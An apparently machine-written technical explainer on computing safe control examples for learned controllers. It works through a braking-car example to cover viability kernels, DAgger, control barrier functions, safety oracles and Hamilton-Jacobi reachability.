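# Generating safe control examples with reachability, model predictive control and shooting methods

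## Dynamics, safe sets and learned controllers

Safe control means keeping a machine out of states it must never enter, such as a car touching a wall or a drone touching a tree. A controller is the program that picks the machine's actions. Engineers can derive a controller by hand from a mathematical model, or fit one, usually a neural network, to examples that each pair a situation with a good action. Human experts often supply these examples. When no expert is available, or when experts stay too far from danger to show what to do near it, a computer can calculate the examples from a model of the machine and a map of the obstacles. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, model predictive control and shooting methods are three ways to do this.

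### State, control and failure

The state x is the list of numbers that describe the system now: position, speed, heading and whatever else matters for what happens next. The control u is the input the controller can choose, such as an acceleration or a turn rate. Motors and brakes have limits, so u must lie in some set U. The model of the system, its dynamics, is a differential equation,

dx/dt = f(x, u),

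which gives the rate of change of the state for every state and control. A controller (in the learning literature, a policy) is a function π that takes the state and returns a control, u = π(x). Computers act at ticks of a clock, so many works write the model in steps instead, with the next state as a function of the present state and control. The ideas carry over with little change.

Wind, slopes and slippery floors also affect how a machine moves, and the controller does not choose them. They enter the model as a disturbance w, giving dx/dt = f(x, u, w). One can treat w as random, or assume only that it stays within known bounds and plan for the worst case. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) models the worst case as a game in which an opponent picks w with knowledge of the control. Real wind does not react to the controller, but a guarantee has to cover every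 wind that could blow, including the worst one for the chosen control.

The failure set F holds the states that the system must never enter. A simple case shows how it interacts with the dynamics. A car drives straight at a wall. Its state is the distance d to the wall and its speed v towards it, and its control is an acceleration u between −2 and 2 m/s². The dynamics are

dd/dt = −v, dv/dt = u,

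and the failure set is d < 0. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, use nearly the same problem to test learned controllers.

### Clear now and clear forever

Suppose the car brakes as hard as it can. It takes v/2 seconds to stop and covers v²/4 metres on the way. No other control stops it in less, so a car moving towards the wall can avoid it forever exactly when

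v²/4 ≤ d.

In State A the car is 10 m from the wall at 6 m/s. It needs 9 m to stop, so it can stop with a metre to spare. In State B it is also 10 m away, but at 7 m/s it needs 12.25 m. Even under full braking, it hits the wall after 2 seconds at 3 m/s. A collision checker that uses only distance passes both states. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) makes the same point about robots in general: speed, orientation or a nearby moving object can make a collision unavoidable while there is still space between the robot and the obstacle.

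A controller therefore cannot stay safe just by checking, at each step, that the next state lies outside F, because, as *Safe Value Functions* (2021) explains, that constraint may at some point become impossible to satisfy. The controller needs a controlled-invariant set, which is a set of states in which some choice of controls can keep the system forever. The car has many such sets. The standstill states with d ≥ 0 form one, since the car can stay put. The states with v²/2 ≤ d form a larger one, since braking at 1 m/s² is enough to keep the car inside it.

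The viability kernel is the largest controlled-invariant set outside the failure set. *VBOC* (2023) defines it as the set of starting states from which some infinite sequence of allowed controls keeps every later state within the constraints. For the car, it is the region v²/4 ≤ d. A system that leaves the kernel reaches failure in finite time whatever the controller does. Reachability researchers compute the backward reachable set, which contains the states from which failure is unavoidable. The kernel is the complement of this set, as *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) notes.

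Disturbances shrink the kernel. If the road slopes down towards the wall and reduces the maximum deceleration by 0.5 m/s², stopping from State A takes 12 m, but only 10 m are available.

The kernel determines which actions are safe as well as which states are. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021) shows that a controller is safe if and only if, from every state in the kernel, it picks an action that leads back into the kernel. The dangerous cases are those where the state is in the kernel but the action leads out of it, which *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) calls the critical set. Suppose the car's controller acts every 0.2 seconds. If it coasts for one step from State A, the car is then 8.8 m from the wall at 6 m/s and needs 9 m to stop, so it can no longer avoid a collision. If it brakes fully for that step, it keeps its one-metre margin.

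A learned controller can crash from a state inside the viability kernel if it does not choose the controls that would keep it safe. Hao and colleagues trained five reinforcement-learning methods, which learn by trial and error from a reward, on the braking problem and ran each from the same 15 starting states. Three of them (PPO-Lag, P3O and CUP) each violated the physical stopping condition from at least one start. A fourth, CPO, always stopped in time, but its driving cost was on average 39% above the optimum. Only their own method was both safe from every start and close to optimal, with a cost about 1% above the optimum. Finding the safety boundary by trial and error is evidently not trivial, even though this problem has only two state variables and its boundary can be written on one line.

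### Learning a controller from state-action pairs

Behaviour cloning trains a controller to imitate an expert instead of learning by trial and error. It collects pairs (x, u) of states and expert actions and fits a network to them by supervised learning.

Unlike a wrong label on a photograph, a wrong action changes the next input. After a small error the system is in a state slightly unlike those in the data, where the network is less accurate, so the next error is likely to be larger. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if the copy errs with probability ε on the states that the expert visits, its extra cost over T steps is at most T²ε. With ε at one in a thousand and T at 100, that is 10 mistakes, against 0.1 if errors did not compound. The bound is tight, since on some problems the cost does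 grow with the square of T.

Near the edge of the safe set, even a small control error can cause a collision. If a network outputs −1.7 instead of −2 throughout the stop from State A, the error looks small in a table of training losses, but the system needs 10.6 m to stop and hits the wall.

More demonstrations of the usual kind do not help much. A careful driver who always brakes at 1 m/s² and stops just at the wall is travelling at 6 m/s when 18 m away, and at about 4.5 m/s when 10 m away. A thousand such approaches contain no state like A, and so no example of what to do there. Competent experts avoid the edge of the viability kernel, so a learner that drifts towards the edge has no data there.

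Ross and colleagues saw this in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track from which the kart can fall. A linear controller, which computed the steering as a weighted sum of pixel colours and was trained on a human's laps, did not improve as they added laps, since the laps were nearly all alike and showed no recoveries. Their remedy was DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows:

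1. Collect trajectories driven by the expert and train a first policy on them.
2. Let the learned policy drive, and record the states it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones, retrain on the whole set, and go back to step 2.

During collection, the expert may also take over some steps so that poor early policies do not fill the data with useless states. With one lap of about 1,000 data points per round, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

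The second test, on Super Mario Bros., is closer to computed examples because the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The planner always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the cloned policy had no examples of what to do right against one and often got stuck there. DAgger added the planner's actions in those positions to the training data, and the policy learned to get free.

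DAgger's guarantee improves on that of plain cloning only if the expert can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes. Let r be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, some policy in the sequence has an extra cost of about rTε, where ε is now the error on states the learners visited. If the expert can recover quickly from any mistake, r is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If it cannot, r may be as large as T, and the bound is no better than that of plain cloning. The expert cannot recover from a crash, and once the car has slipped from a state like A to one like B, no action the expert suggests can prevent one. DAgger therefore has to query the expert while the state is still inside the kernel, preferably close to its edge.

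A human is a poor source of actions for that many states, which are hard to reach safely and harder to judge, so a program can be the expert instead. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes the common practice of running a slow model predictive controller offline, storing its states and inputs, and training a network to reproduce them. The network then computes inputs much faster than the original controller, and in constant time. An expert program that supplies actions from which the system can stay safe forever is a safety oracle.

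### Control barrier functions

Copying actions is one use for safe examples. Another is to learn a function that marks out a safe set and then use it to correct whatever a controller proposes. The standard tool is the control barrier function, or CBF. Let h be a smooth function of the state, and let C be the set where h(x) ≥ 0. Then h is a CBF if, at every state x under consideration, some allowed control u satisfies

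∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where ∇h is the gradient of h and α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, often just a positive constant times h. The left side is the rate at which h changes under u. At the boundary, where h = 0, the condition forbids any further decrease. Deeper inside, h may fall, but more slowly the closer it gets to zero.

The modern definition allows h to decrease inside the set, whereas earlier ones required that it never decrease anywhere. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) argue in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* that the older rule is too restrictive. For the car, let h = d − v²/4, the stopping margin. Its rate of change is −v(1 + u/2), which is negative for any u above −2 when the car is moving. Under the older rule, the car would therefore have to brake fully even 100 m from the wall.

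Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the main result. If h is a CBF and its gradient does not vanish on the boundary of C, then any sufficiently regular controller that satisfies the inequality keeps the system in C. There is a converse for closed and bounded sets with the same property at the boundary: if some controller keeps the system in C, then h is a CBF on C. The definition therefore gives away nothing that another controller could have used. (Some works flip the sign and take h ≤ 0 as safe, among them the survey by Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*.)

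For most vehicles and robots f depends on u linearly, apart from a constant term, and the CBF condition is then a linear inequality in u. This makes it cheap to use as a safety filter. Given a proposed action u_nom, from a learned policy or anything else, the filter solves a small quadratic program, here in the form given by *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026):

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² over u in U, subject to ∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −αh(x), with α now a positive constant.

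The result is the allowed action closest to the proposed one. For the car with α = 1 per second, the constraint is u ≤ −2 + 2h/v. At 100 m and 6 m/s, it rules out no available action. At State A, where h = 1, it requires u ≤ −1.67, so if the policy proposes coasting, the filter applies −1.67 instead. On the boundary, where h = 0, only full braking at u = −2 is allowed. At State B, where h = −2.25, the constraint would require braking harder than −2, so the program has no solution. No filter can help there, because the car needed to brake earlier.

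In simulation, Schoellig and colleagues put a CBF filter around a reinforcement learner that had to balance a pole on a cart while keeping the cart within fixed bounds. The filtered learner kept to the bounds and reached high scores in fewer trials than the unfiltered one.

All of this depends on having a good h. The distance d itself does not work, because its rate of change, −v, does not contain the control. Extensions of the CBF handle this by constraining the second derivative as well, but the resulting condition can conflict with the control limits. One textbook choice of gains for the car gives the condition u ≤ d − 2v. At State A, full braking only just satisfies it. After a tenth of a second of full braking, the car is at d = 9.41 m and v = 5.8 m/s, and the condition becomes u ≤ −2.19, which requires more braking than the car has. The program then has no solution, even though the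 car is on course to stop with a metre left. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests for when this conflict can arise in linear systems.

Simulating an emergency manoeuvre gives a better h. Ames and colleagues fix a manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving, and set h(x) to the smallest clearance that the system would reach if it began the manoeuvre at x. For the car with full braking, this again gives d − v²/4, and so the exact kernel. In more complex settings, a single manoeuvre usually misses safe states from which a different one would have worked, and computing h and its gradient by simulation takes much more computation as the number of state variables grows. Researchers are therefore interested in fitting h, like the policy, to computed examples.

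### The optimal control problem

All three ways of computing the examples start from the same problem. Given a starting state x₀, find a control signal u(t) that minimises

∫₀ᵀ c(x(t), u(t)) dt + q(x(T))

subject to

- dx/dt = f(x, u), with x(0) = x₀;
- u(t) in U at every time;
- x(t) outside F at every time from 0 to T.

The cost terms c and q can represent fuel, travel time or distance from a desired action. When only safety matters, one can instead maximise the smallest clearance along the path. The map of obstacles enters the problem through F. The horizon T is the length of time over which the plan has to hold.

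The main difficulty is the horizon T, because safety must hold for all later time but a computer plans over a finite period. With T = 1 second, the problem has a solution from State B. The car brakes fully and after one second is 4 m from the wall at 5 m/s, with no constraint broken. Any T up to 2 seconds also makes State B look safe. If the plan must end at a standstill, the problem has no solution, because no allowed control brings the car to rest in 10 m. Model predictive control and shooting can both use an end condition of this kind, which requires the plan to end in a terminal set from which the system can stay safe. Reachability instead solves the problem for all starting states together and extends T until the set of states from which a violation is unavoidable stops growing.

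## What a safety oracle must return

An optimiser that solves this problem produces one trajectory from one starting state, but a learner needs examples from many states. *Incremental Composition of Learned Control Barrier Functions in Unknown Environments* (Lutkus, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a program must return to supply them. The motivating case is a robot exploring an unmapped place, such as an abandoned warehouse during search and rescue. The robot scans its surroundings, learns a CBF for the scanned area, drives to the edge of that area and scans again. Each round of learning needs new safe state-action pairs.

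### The definition

The definition uses these symbols:

- x is the full state, and q is the part of it that the sensor can check for obstacles, usually the position.
- C is the set of states clear of obstacles, which the robot does not know in advance.
- x_s is the state in which the robot takes a scan, and R is the region that the scan covers.
- M is the measurement map. M(x_s), also written C_loc, is the free part of R. Any position in R but outside C_loc is blocked, whatever the speed or heading.
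- O is the oracle. It takes C_loc and returns a finite list of pairs (x_1, u_1), …, (x_N, u_N).

A pair (x_i, u_i) may be on the list only if some control signal u(t), with u(0) = u_i, keeps q(t) in C_loc for all t ≥ 0 when the system starts from x_i. The oracle need not return this signal, called the safe continuation.

For the braking car, q is the distance d to the wall. If a scan shows the 10 m up to the wall is free, the list may include State A (10 m, 6 m/s) paired with full braking, but no pair that starts from State B (10 m, 7 m/s). The definition sets no minimum number of pairs, so a program that returns an empty list satisfies it. Lutkus and colleagues name Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, safe model predictive control and obstacle-aware shooting as possible safety oracles.

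### What the sensor leaves out

A LiDAR, or laser scanner, returns free and blocked positions. It does not show which speeds and headings are safe at a free position, or which action to take there. States A and B look the same in a scan, so for each free position the oracle must work out which combinations of speed and heading still allow a safe continuation, and attach an action to each.

Lutkus and colleagues also consider a way to do without example actions. Suppose the dynamics have the form f(x) + g(x)u and the allowed controls are those with ‖u‖ ≤ u_max. The best rate of change of h that any control can achieve then has a closed form, and the CBF condition becomes

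∇h · f + u_max ‖gᵀ∇h‖* ≥ −α(h),

where ‖·‖* is the dual norm (for a single control, the absolute value). For the car with h = d − v²/4, the left side is −v + 2(v/2) = 0, so the condition holds wherever h ≥ 0, and nobody had to supply an action. The drawback is that fitting h is no longer a convex problem, so a solver may stop at a poor answer. The formula also leaves the deeper problem untouched, since the learner still has to know which speeds and headings are safe.

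Requiring q(t) to stay in C_loc treats everything beyond the scan as an obstacle, because any position the robot has not scanned could be blocked. Suppose the car's sensor reaches 8 m and shows clear road. At 6 m/s the car needs 9 m to stop, so no pair at that speed qualifies, even if the road is clear for a kilometre. The highest speed that qualifies is about 5.7 m/s. These labels are cautious, and a later scan can relax them.

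### How long the action must last

Taken literally in continuous time, the definition accepts every allowed control u_i at any state x_i in the viability kernel, so the actions on a list of safe pairs would carry no information. To see this, let u*(t) be a safe continuation from x_i, and change its value to u_i only at t = 0. The state is an integral of the dynamics over time, so a change at a single instant doesn't alter the trajectory, and (x_i, u_i) meets the definition. At 9 m and 6 m/s, where only full braking avoids the wall, the pair with full acceleration would count as safe.

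One fix is to hold the action for a time τ. The pair is safe if the system stays clear while the action lasts and is still in the kernel when it ends. This fits a digital controller, which keeps each output constant until its next tick. Which actions are safe then depends on τ. From State A, with τ = 0.1 s, any acceleration up to 1.3 m/s² is safe. With τ = 0.2 s the car must brake at 0.33 m/s² or harder, and with τ = 0.5 s at 1.3 m/s² or harder. A dataset of safe pairs is therefore incomplete without its hold time, because a controller with a longer tick can crash on correctly labelled data. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses a test of this type during training. The method simulates each action on a grid for a fixed time and discards those that end in a state already classed as unsafe. Since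 it checks only the end state, the time has to be too short for the system to pass all the way through an obstacle.

The other repair is to require that x_i and u_i satisfy the CBF condition for some h. That condition limits a rate of change, which depends on the action at a single instant. In their experiments, Lutkus and colleagues choose the action that raises the reachability value function fastest. With that function as h, this action satisfies the CBF condition wherever any action does. The definition as worded still has the gap, but their data avoid it.

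### Four kinds of answer

Different works use "oracle" for programs that return different things. The table shows four possible outputs for State A when the car holds each action for 0.2 s.

| Kind of answer | Answer at State A | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on a state | Safe | Find an action, using the model |
| Verdict on a pair | Full braking safe, coasting unsafe | Propose actions to test |
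| One safe action | −2 m/s² | Nothing, but other goals have no say |
| Set of all safe actions | −2 to about −0.33 m/s² | Choose from the set |

The definition above yields one safe action for each listed state, or several if the program lists the state more than once.

A CBF takes only a state as input, so a controller that uses one to judge an action needs a model at run time to predict where the action leads. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the CBF with a function Q(x, u) of state and action. Every state in the paper's safe set has at least one action with Q(x, u) ≤ 0, and every such action leads to another state in the set. A controller can therefore use Q to find a set of safe actions without a model. The method works in discrete time, where an action lasts a full step, so the single-instant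 problem does not arise. However, Q has more inputs than a CBF, three instead of two for the car.

Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, ask their oracle only whether a state-action pair is safe. Their example is a cleaning robot that must not roll down the stairs, with its owner as the oracle. The robot may ask only about states it has already visited, and only between runs. Their algorithm, SABRE, keeps every candidate safety rule that fits the answers so far, steers the robot towards states where the candidates give different results, and asks about those. It never takes an unsafe action in training, provided that the true rule is among the candidates and that the robot has one safe policy from the start, such as not moving. Finding such a policy is most of the problem for a car at speed.

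Yes-or-no answers also give little information about neighbouring states. In an example from Bennett and colleagues, the safety rule is a linear function of one variable. Binary labels leave every state between the safe and unsafe examples undecided, whereas numerical values, even noisy ones, show roughly where the line crosses zero. A computed oracle can often supply such a number (for State A, a stopping margin of 1 m), which is worth storing with the pair.

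Pflueger and Everett (2025), in *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control*, do without the obstacle map as well. Their method, SAVMPC, judges a proposed action with nothing but a simulator:

1. Simulate the action from the current state x to get the next state x′.
2. Search for a control sequence of at most T steps that brings the simulated system back to within a distance δ of x.
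3. If the search succeeds, accept the action and keep the sequence as a backup plan. Otherwise draw another action from the policy, and abandon the run after a set number of failures.

The method assumes that a system can never leave the unsafe set once it enters, so x′ must be safe if the system can get from there back to a known safe state x. This test is stricter than safety itself, since a robot that drops off a kerb into an empty yard is safe but fails the test because it cannot go back. The test is also slightly too loose, because it only requires the system to come within δ of x.

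To measure the effect of δ, SAVMPC was compared with a true oracle on 300,000 random runs of ten steps each among 15 obstacles. With δ = 0.075 the two disagreed 264,064 times, at an average distance of 0.302 from the nearest constraint. With δ = 0.15 they disagreed 27,974 times, at an average distance of 0.081. Neither setting produced a false-safe label. The robot followed a kinematic model, in which speed is an input and not part of the state, so it had no braking distance, which made the test easier. A second test, with a pole balanced on a cart, involved momentum. A reinforcement learner that used SAVMPC to screen its actions never broke the constraint in training and ended with an average reward of 534, against 538 with the true oracle. The same learner without a screen broke the constraint in 77% of episodes.

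### From pairs to a barrier function

Lutkus and colleagues turn their pairs into a CBF with a method from Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*. The function has the form h(x) = θ · φ(x) − b, where φ is a list of fixed basis functions, θ holds the weights to learn and b is a positive constant. The data fall into three groups. The safe set holds pairs well inside the safe region, the buffer set holds pairs near its edge, and the unsafe set holds states without actions. The Learning-CBF program is then:

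minimise ‖θ‖² subject to

- h(x_i) ≥ γ_safe for every safe state;
- h(x_i) ≤ −γ_unsafe for every unsafe state;
- ∇h(x_i) · f(x_i, u_i) + α(h(x_i)) ≥ γ_dyn for every safe and buffer pair.

The three γ are positive margins. If α is linear, every constraint is linear in θ, so the problem is a convex quadratic program, and a solver finds the optimal θ or shows that no θ satisfies the constraints.

The actions appear only in the derivative constraint, where u_i is the example of an allowed control that satisfies the CBF condition. *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) points out that using the expert's action instead of the best possible one can make the result conservative. Robey and colleagues therefore advise that experts demonstrate how to move away from the unsafe set, because a strong evasive action satisfies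 the constraint without a steep h. If an oracle can choose among safe actions, this advice favours the one that increases the safety margin fastest.

The buffer gives h room to fall from γ_safe to −γ_unsafe. If safe and unsafe samples were close together, h would have to be very steep between them. The program therefore drops the requirement h ≥ γ_safe for pairs closer to an unsafe sample than (γ_safe + γ_unsafe)/L_h, where L_h is the largest slope allowed for h.

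So far the constraints hold only at the samples, and the system will spend nearly all its time between them. Robey and colleagues prove when h is valid there too. Let D be a region, clear of obstacles, in which every state lies within ε of a safe or buffer sample. Let N be a layer around D in which every state lies within ε̄ of an unsafe sample. Write q_i(x) for the left side of the derivative constraint at state x with the action fixed at u_i, and let L_q bound its slope (its Lipschitz constant). Then

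- ε̄ < γ_unsafe/L_h makes h negative throughout N;
- ε ≤ γ_safe/L_h makes h at least zero within ε of every safe sample;
- ε ≤ γ_dyn/L_q makes the CBF condition hold throughout D.

The proofs all use the same argument. Any state x in D is at most ε from a sample x_i, where q_i is at least γ_dyn. Over that distance q_i can fall by at most L_q ε, so q_i(x) ≥ γ_dyn − L_q ε ≥ 0, and the action that works at x_i also works at x. When all three conditions hold, the set where h ≥ 0 lies inside D, and h is a valid CBF there.

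A positive γ_dyn excludes some states near the kernel's edge. On the curve v²/4 = d, full braking just keeps the car on the curve. If a smooth h is zero along the curve, its best rate of change there is therefore exactly zero, and no pair on the curve can meet the derivative constraint. The zero line of h must therefore lie further inside the kernel.

The number of samples is a bigger problem. Covering a region of diameter r in n state variables takes on the order of (r/ε)ⁿ samples. With r/ε = 100, the car needs ten thousand samples, a system with three state variables needs a million, and one with six needs a trillion. Demonstrations reduce the number by concentrating samples in the part of the state space that matters for the task.

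Robey and colleagues checked all the conditions for a system with two state variables. With ε = 0.0167, ε̄ = 0.033 and margins of 0.1 (safe), 0.3 (unsafe) and 0.01 (derivative), the slope of q_i could be at most 0.6. They found that the conditions held at every sample, but they computed the slope at the sample itself, which estimates the slope nearby without strictly bounding it. The learned safe set was a ring with radii of about 0.23 and 0.40, inside a ring of data with radii of about 0.13 and 0.47. The margins and the buffer excluded nearly half the area that the data covered.

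The check is much harder for neural networks. Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general, and simple upper bounds are loose. The derivative constraint also needs a bound on how fast the network's gradient changes, and Robey and colleagues knew of no general method for finding one except sampling. Engineers usually turn the constraints into penalties in a training loss, but a low loss does not prove that h is valid.

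### Why safe labels are easier to trust

Proving that a pair is safe takes only one control signal that works, but proving that a state is unsafe requires ruling out every control signal, which a failed search does not do. Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same asymmetry for trial-and-error learning in a deterministic simulator. A safe run shows that safety is possible from its starting conditions, while a crash may only show that the policy was poor. They trained a classifier that treats safe runs as reliable evidence and gives crashes less weight, and used it to choose starting conditions for further training. The resulting policies covered over 50% more of the difficult starting conditions than the best earlier method.

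A safe label also needs a condition on how the run ends, because a run can stop before a collision happens, as a one-second run from State B does. He et al. label a run safe only if it satisfies the constraints throughout and ends in a terminal set, where the task is complete or a known controller can keep the system safe. If a run fails this check, they place all its states outside the expert's safe set. These labels apply only to that expert, since a better controller might have avoided the failure from some of the same states.

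The Learning-CBF program cannot do without unsafe examples. If it had none, a function with the same positive value everywhere could satisfy every constraint. Obstacles in the scan supply some that are certain, but the program also needs examples wherever the safe data end. There are several ways to get them:

- Robey and colleagues sample states from a layer around the safe data. These samples need no actions, but Yang and Sibai note that the sampling is inefficient when there are many state variables.
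- Lindemann and colleagues find the edge of the data itself. For each safe state they count how many other states have it among their k nearest neighbours. States at the edge have low counts, and the algorithm relabels them as unsafe.
- Castañeda and colleagues, whose method Yang and Sibai describe, clone the expert, pick actions that the clone would rarely choose, and mark the states they lead to as unsafe.
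- Yang and Sibai use a reference controller that ignores safety. They train a classifier to mark as unsafe the states that this controller tends to visit and the expert avoids.

All four methods can mark safe states as unsafe, and the relabelling method does so on purpose. These errors shrink the learned set and make the robot overly cautious. A false-safe label is worse because the filter may then treat a state as safe when a crash is unavoidable from it. Reachability can supply both safe and unsafe labels because its value function accounts for every control.

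### The Dubins-car study

Lutkus and colleagues tested the whole procedure in simulation on a Dubins car, which drives at constant speed and controls only its turn rate. Its state is its position (q¹, q²) and heading θ, with

dq¹/dt = v cos θ, dq²/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = u,

where v = 0.1 and |u| ≤ 0.4. The tightest circle it can drive has a radius of v/0.4 = 0.25. The car cannot stop, so a safe continuation has to keep turning inside the scanned area forever. The scan has a radius of 1.1, which leaves room for that. The environment has four walls and an obstacle in the middle. Each round goes as follows:

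1. The simulated LiDAR returns free and blocked positions.
2. The program adds further blocked positions outside the free ones, to stand for the unknown area beyond the scan.
3. A reachability solver computes a value function V(q¹, q², θ) for this local map. At each free position, the headings with V ≥ 0 are safe.
4. For each safe state, the program picks the turn rate that raises V fastest. Since u affects only θ, this is a full left or full right turn, depending on the sign of ∂V/∂θ.
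5. The Learning-CBF program fits a local function h_i to these pairs.
6. The car drives towards the edge of the area certified so far, with a CBF filter correcting its controls, and takes the next scan.

The car combines what it has learned by taking the maximum, H(x) = max_i h_i(x), so a state counts as safe if any local function certifies it. This fails if some h_i is positive in a place where it had no data. The random Fourier features (cosine waves) that Robey and colleagues used do not rule this out, because they go on oscillating outside the data. Lutkus and colleagues use basis functions that are exactly zero beyond a fixed distance from their centres. With r the distance from the centre, theirs is

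φ(r) = max(0, 1 − r)⁴(1 + 4r)/20,

which vanishes for r ≥ 1. If every centre with a positive weight lies at least 1 inside the region where h_i is valid, those basis functions contribute nothing outside it. Centres with negative weights can only lower h_i, so outside the region h_i ≤ −b < 0.

They prove that H is a valid, though not smooth, CBF on the combined region if each h_i is valid on its own region and, where several local functions are nearly equal, one control can satisfy the derivative conditions of all of them. If no such control exists at some crossing, the car can stay in its present region and try again later.

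In the simulations, the car explored the environment safely within its turn limit. A filter that used only the distance to the nearest obstacle let the car leave the safe set, and would have done so even with unlimited turn rates. As with the braking car, distance fails because its rate of change does not depend directly on the control.

Computing the local reachability solution alone took 2.45 s on average, and 3.55 s with CBF learning added, a 45% overhead that the paper describes as minimal. The extra time is reasonable because it produces a function that the car can keep and combine with later ones. But the solver still accounts for more than two thirds of the total, even though this system has only three state variables.

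A separate test used a system with two state variables, two round obstacles and four walls. Learning four local functions took 5.2 s in total, compared with 14.9 s for one global function fitted to the same data, because each local problem uses only the new data. The combined function is the maximum of the smooth local functions, so it can take shapes that a single smooth function cannot. It certified states closer to an obstacle and let the system reach its target sooner than the global function did.

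The theorem about H assumes that the local functions are valid. Lutkus and colleagues report that they could not always certify this with the conditions of Robey and colleagues, because the Lipschitz constants of their basis functions were sometimes too large. Those conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an uncertified function may still be valid, and the simulated runs were safe. Where the check failed, however, simulation is the only evidence that the combined function is safe.

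### Cost, coverage and guarantee

A comparison of oracles has to consider computation, correctness and coverage of the kernel together. An oracle that returns an empty list needs no computation and is never wrong but covers none of the kernel, while one that marks every state as safe covers all of it but mislabels every unsafe state.

An oracle's computing requirements are the time and memory it needs to produce its pairs, including any preparation before the robot sets out. How they grow with the number of state variables matters more than a single timing. Comparisons between oracles must also account for the number of states labelled, since one reachability solve labels a whole grid while a trajectory optimiser usually handles one starting state at a time.

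Given a free space, an oracle's coverage is the share of that space's viability kernel for which it returns safe pairs. A finite list of points has no volume, so in practice one estimates coverage by drawing test states from the kernel and counting how often the oracle returns a safe pair at the test state or within a distance ε of it. Random draws seldom land near the kernel's boundary, where learners most lack examples, so coverage there should be measured separately.

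Guarantee means what one can prove about every pair on the list: whether safety holds forever or only up to a horizon, against which disturbances, and with how much numerical error. A measured rate of false-safe labels is useful evidence, but weaker than a proof. Pflueger and Everett found no such labels in 300,000 random runs, which at 95% confidence is still compatible with one in every 100,000 runs containing one.

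## What is proved about Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability assigns each state a number, the smallest signed distance to failure along the trajectory from that state under the best controls. The sign determines whether the state is safe, so in theory an oracle built on this number covers the whole viability kernel. However, computing it over the entire state space becomes impractical beyond a handful of state variables.

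### The value function

The method starts from a signed distance l(x), the distance from x to the failure set, which is negative when x is inside the set. For the braking car, l = d. With several obstacles, l is the smallest of their signed distances.

A run of the system over a horizon T scores the smallest l along its path. The control tries to make this score as large as possible and the disturbance tries to make it as small as possible. The value function is the result when both play perfectly:

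V(x, T) = inf over γ, sup over u(·), of min over 0 ≤ t ≤ T of l(x(t)).

Here γ is a strategy that turns the control signal into a disturbance signal. Bansal and colleagues allow only non-anticipative strategies, which may use the control up to the present moment but not its future. Mitchell (2004) points out in *Demonstrating Numerical Convergence to the Analytic Solution of some Backwards Reachable Sets* that whether the control or the disturbance moves first makes no difference if the dynamics split into a part that depends on the control and a part that depends on the disturbance.

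The states x for which V(x, T) is negative form the backward reachable tube. From these states, the worst disturbance can force a failure within time T. The backward reachable set for time T contains only the states from which the system must be in the failure set at exactly time T. Safety checks need the tube because the set can miss earlier failures. For example, a car at State B (10 m, 7 m/s) that brakes fully and then keeps reversing passes through the wall but is 4 m clear of it after 6 seconds, so B is not in the set for that time.

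The value at B falls from 4 m for a 1-second horizon to −2.25 m for a 3.5-second horizon, by which time the car has stopped, and it stays the same for longer horizons. An oracle needs the value function's limit for long horizons, written V(x).

### From the game to an equation

Split a run into a short first step and the rest. The smallest clearance over the run is either the clearance during that step or the smallest clearance afterwards, whichever is less. With x′ for the state after a step of length δ, this gives the dynamic programming rule

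V(x, T) = max over u, min over w, of min{ l(x), V(x′, T − δ) }.

As δ shrinks, two cases remain. The present clearance may already be the smallest of the run, and then V = l. Otherwise the smallest clearance lies ahead, and V stays constant along the path while both sides play their best. The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality combines the two cases:

min{ H(x, ∇V) − ∂V/∂T, l(x) − V } = 0, with V(x, 0) = l(x),

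where H(x, p) = max over u, min over w, of p · f(x, u, w).

The Hamiltonian H, evaluated at p = ∇V, is the best rate of change of V that the control can achieve. The term l − V stops V from rising above l, so a run that passes through an obstacle keeps its low score after coming out the other side.

Once V stops changing as the horizon grows, its time derivative is zero and the equation becomes min{H, l − V} = 0. Both terms are then nonnegative, so wherever the gradient of V exists, H ≥ 0 and some control keeps V from decreasing whatever the disturbance does. Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues use this in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* to prove that the set V ≥ c is controlled invariant for every c ≥ 0. From any state with V < 0, the worst disturbance forces a failure. The set V ≥ 0 is therefore the whole viability kernel under the worst-case disturbance.

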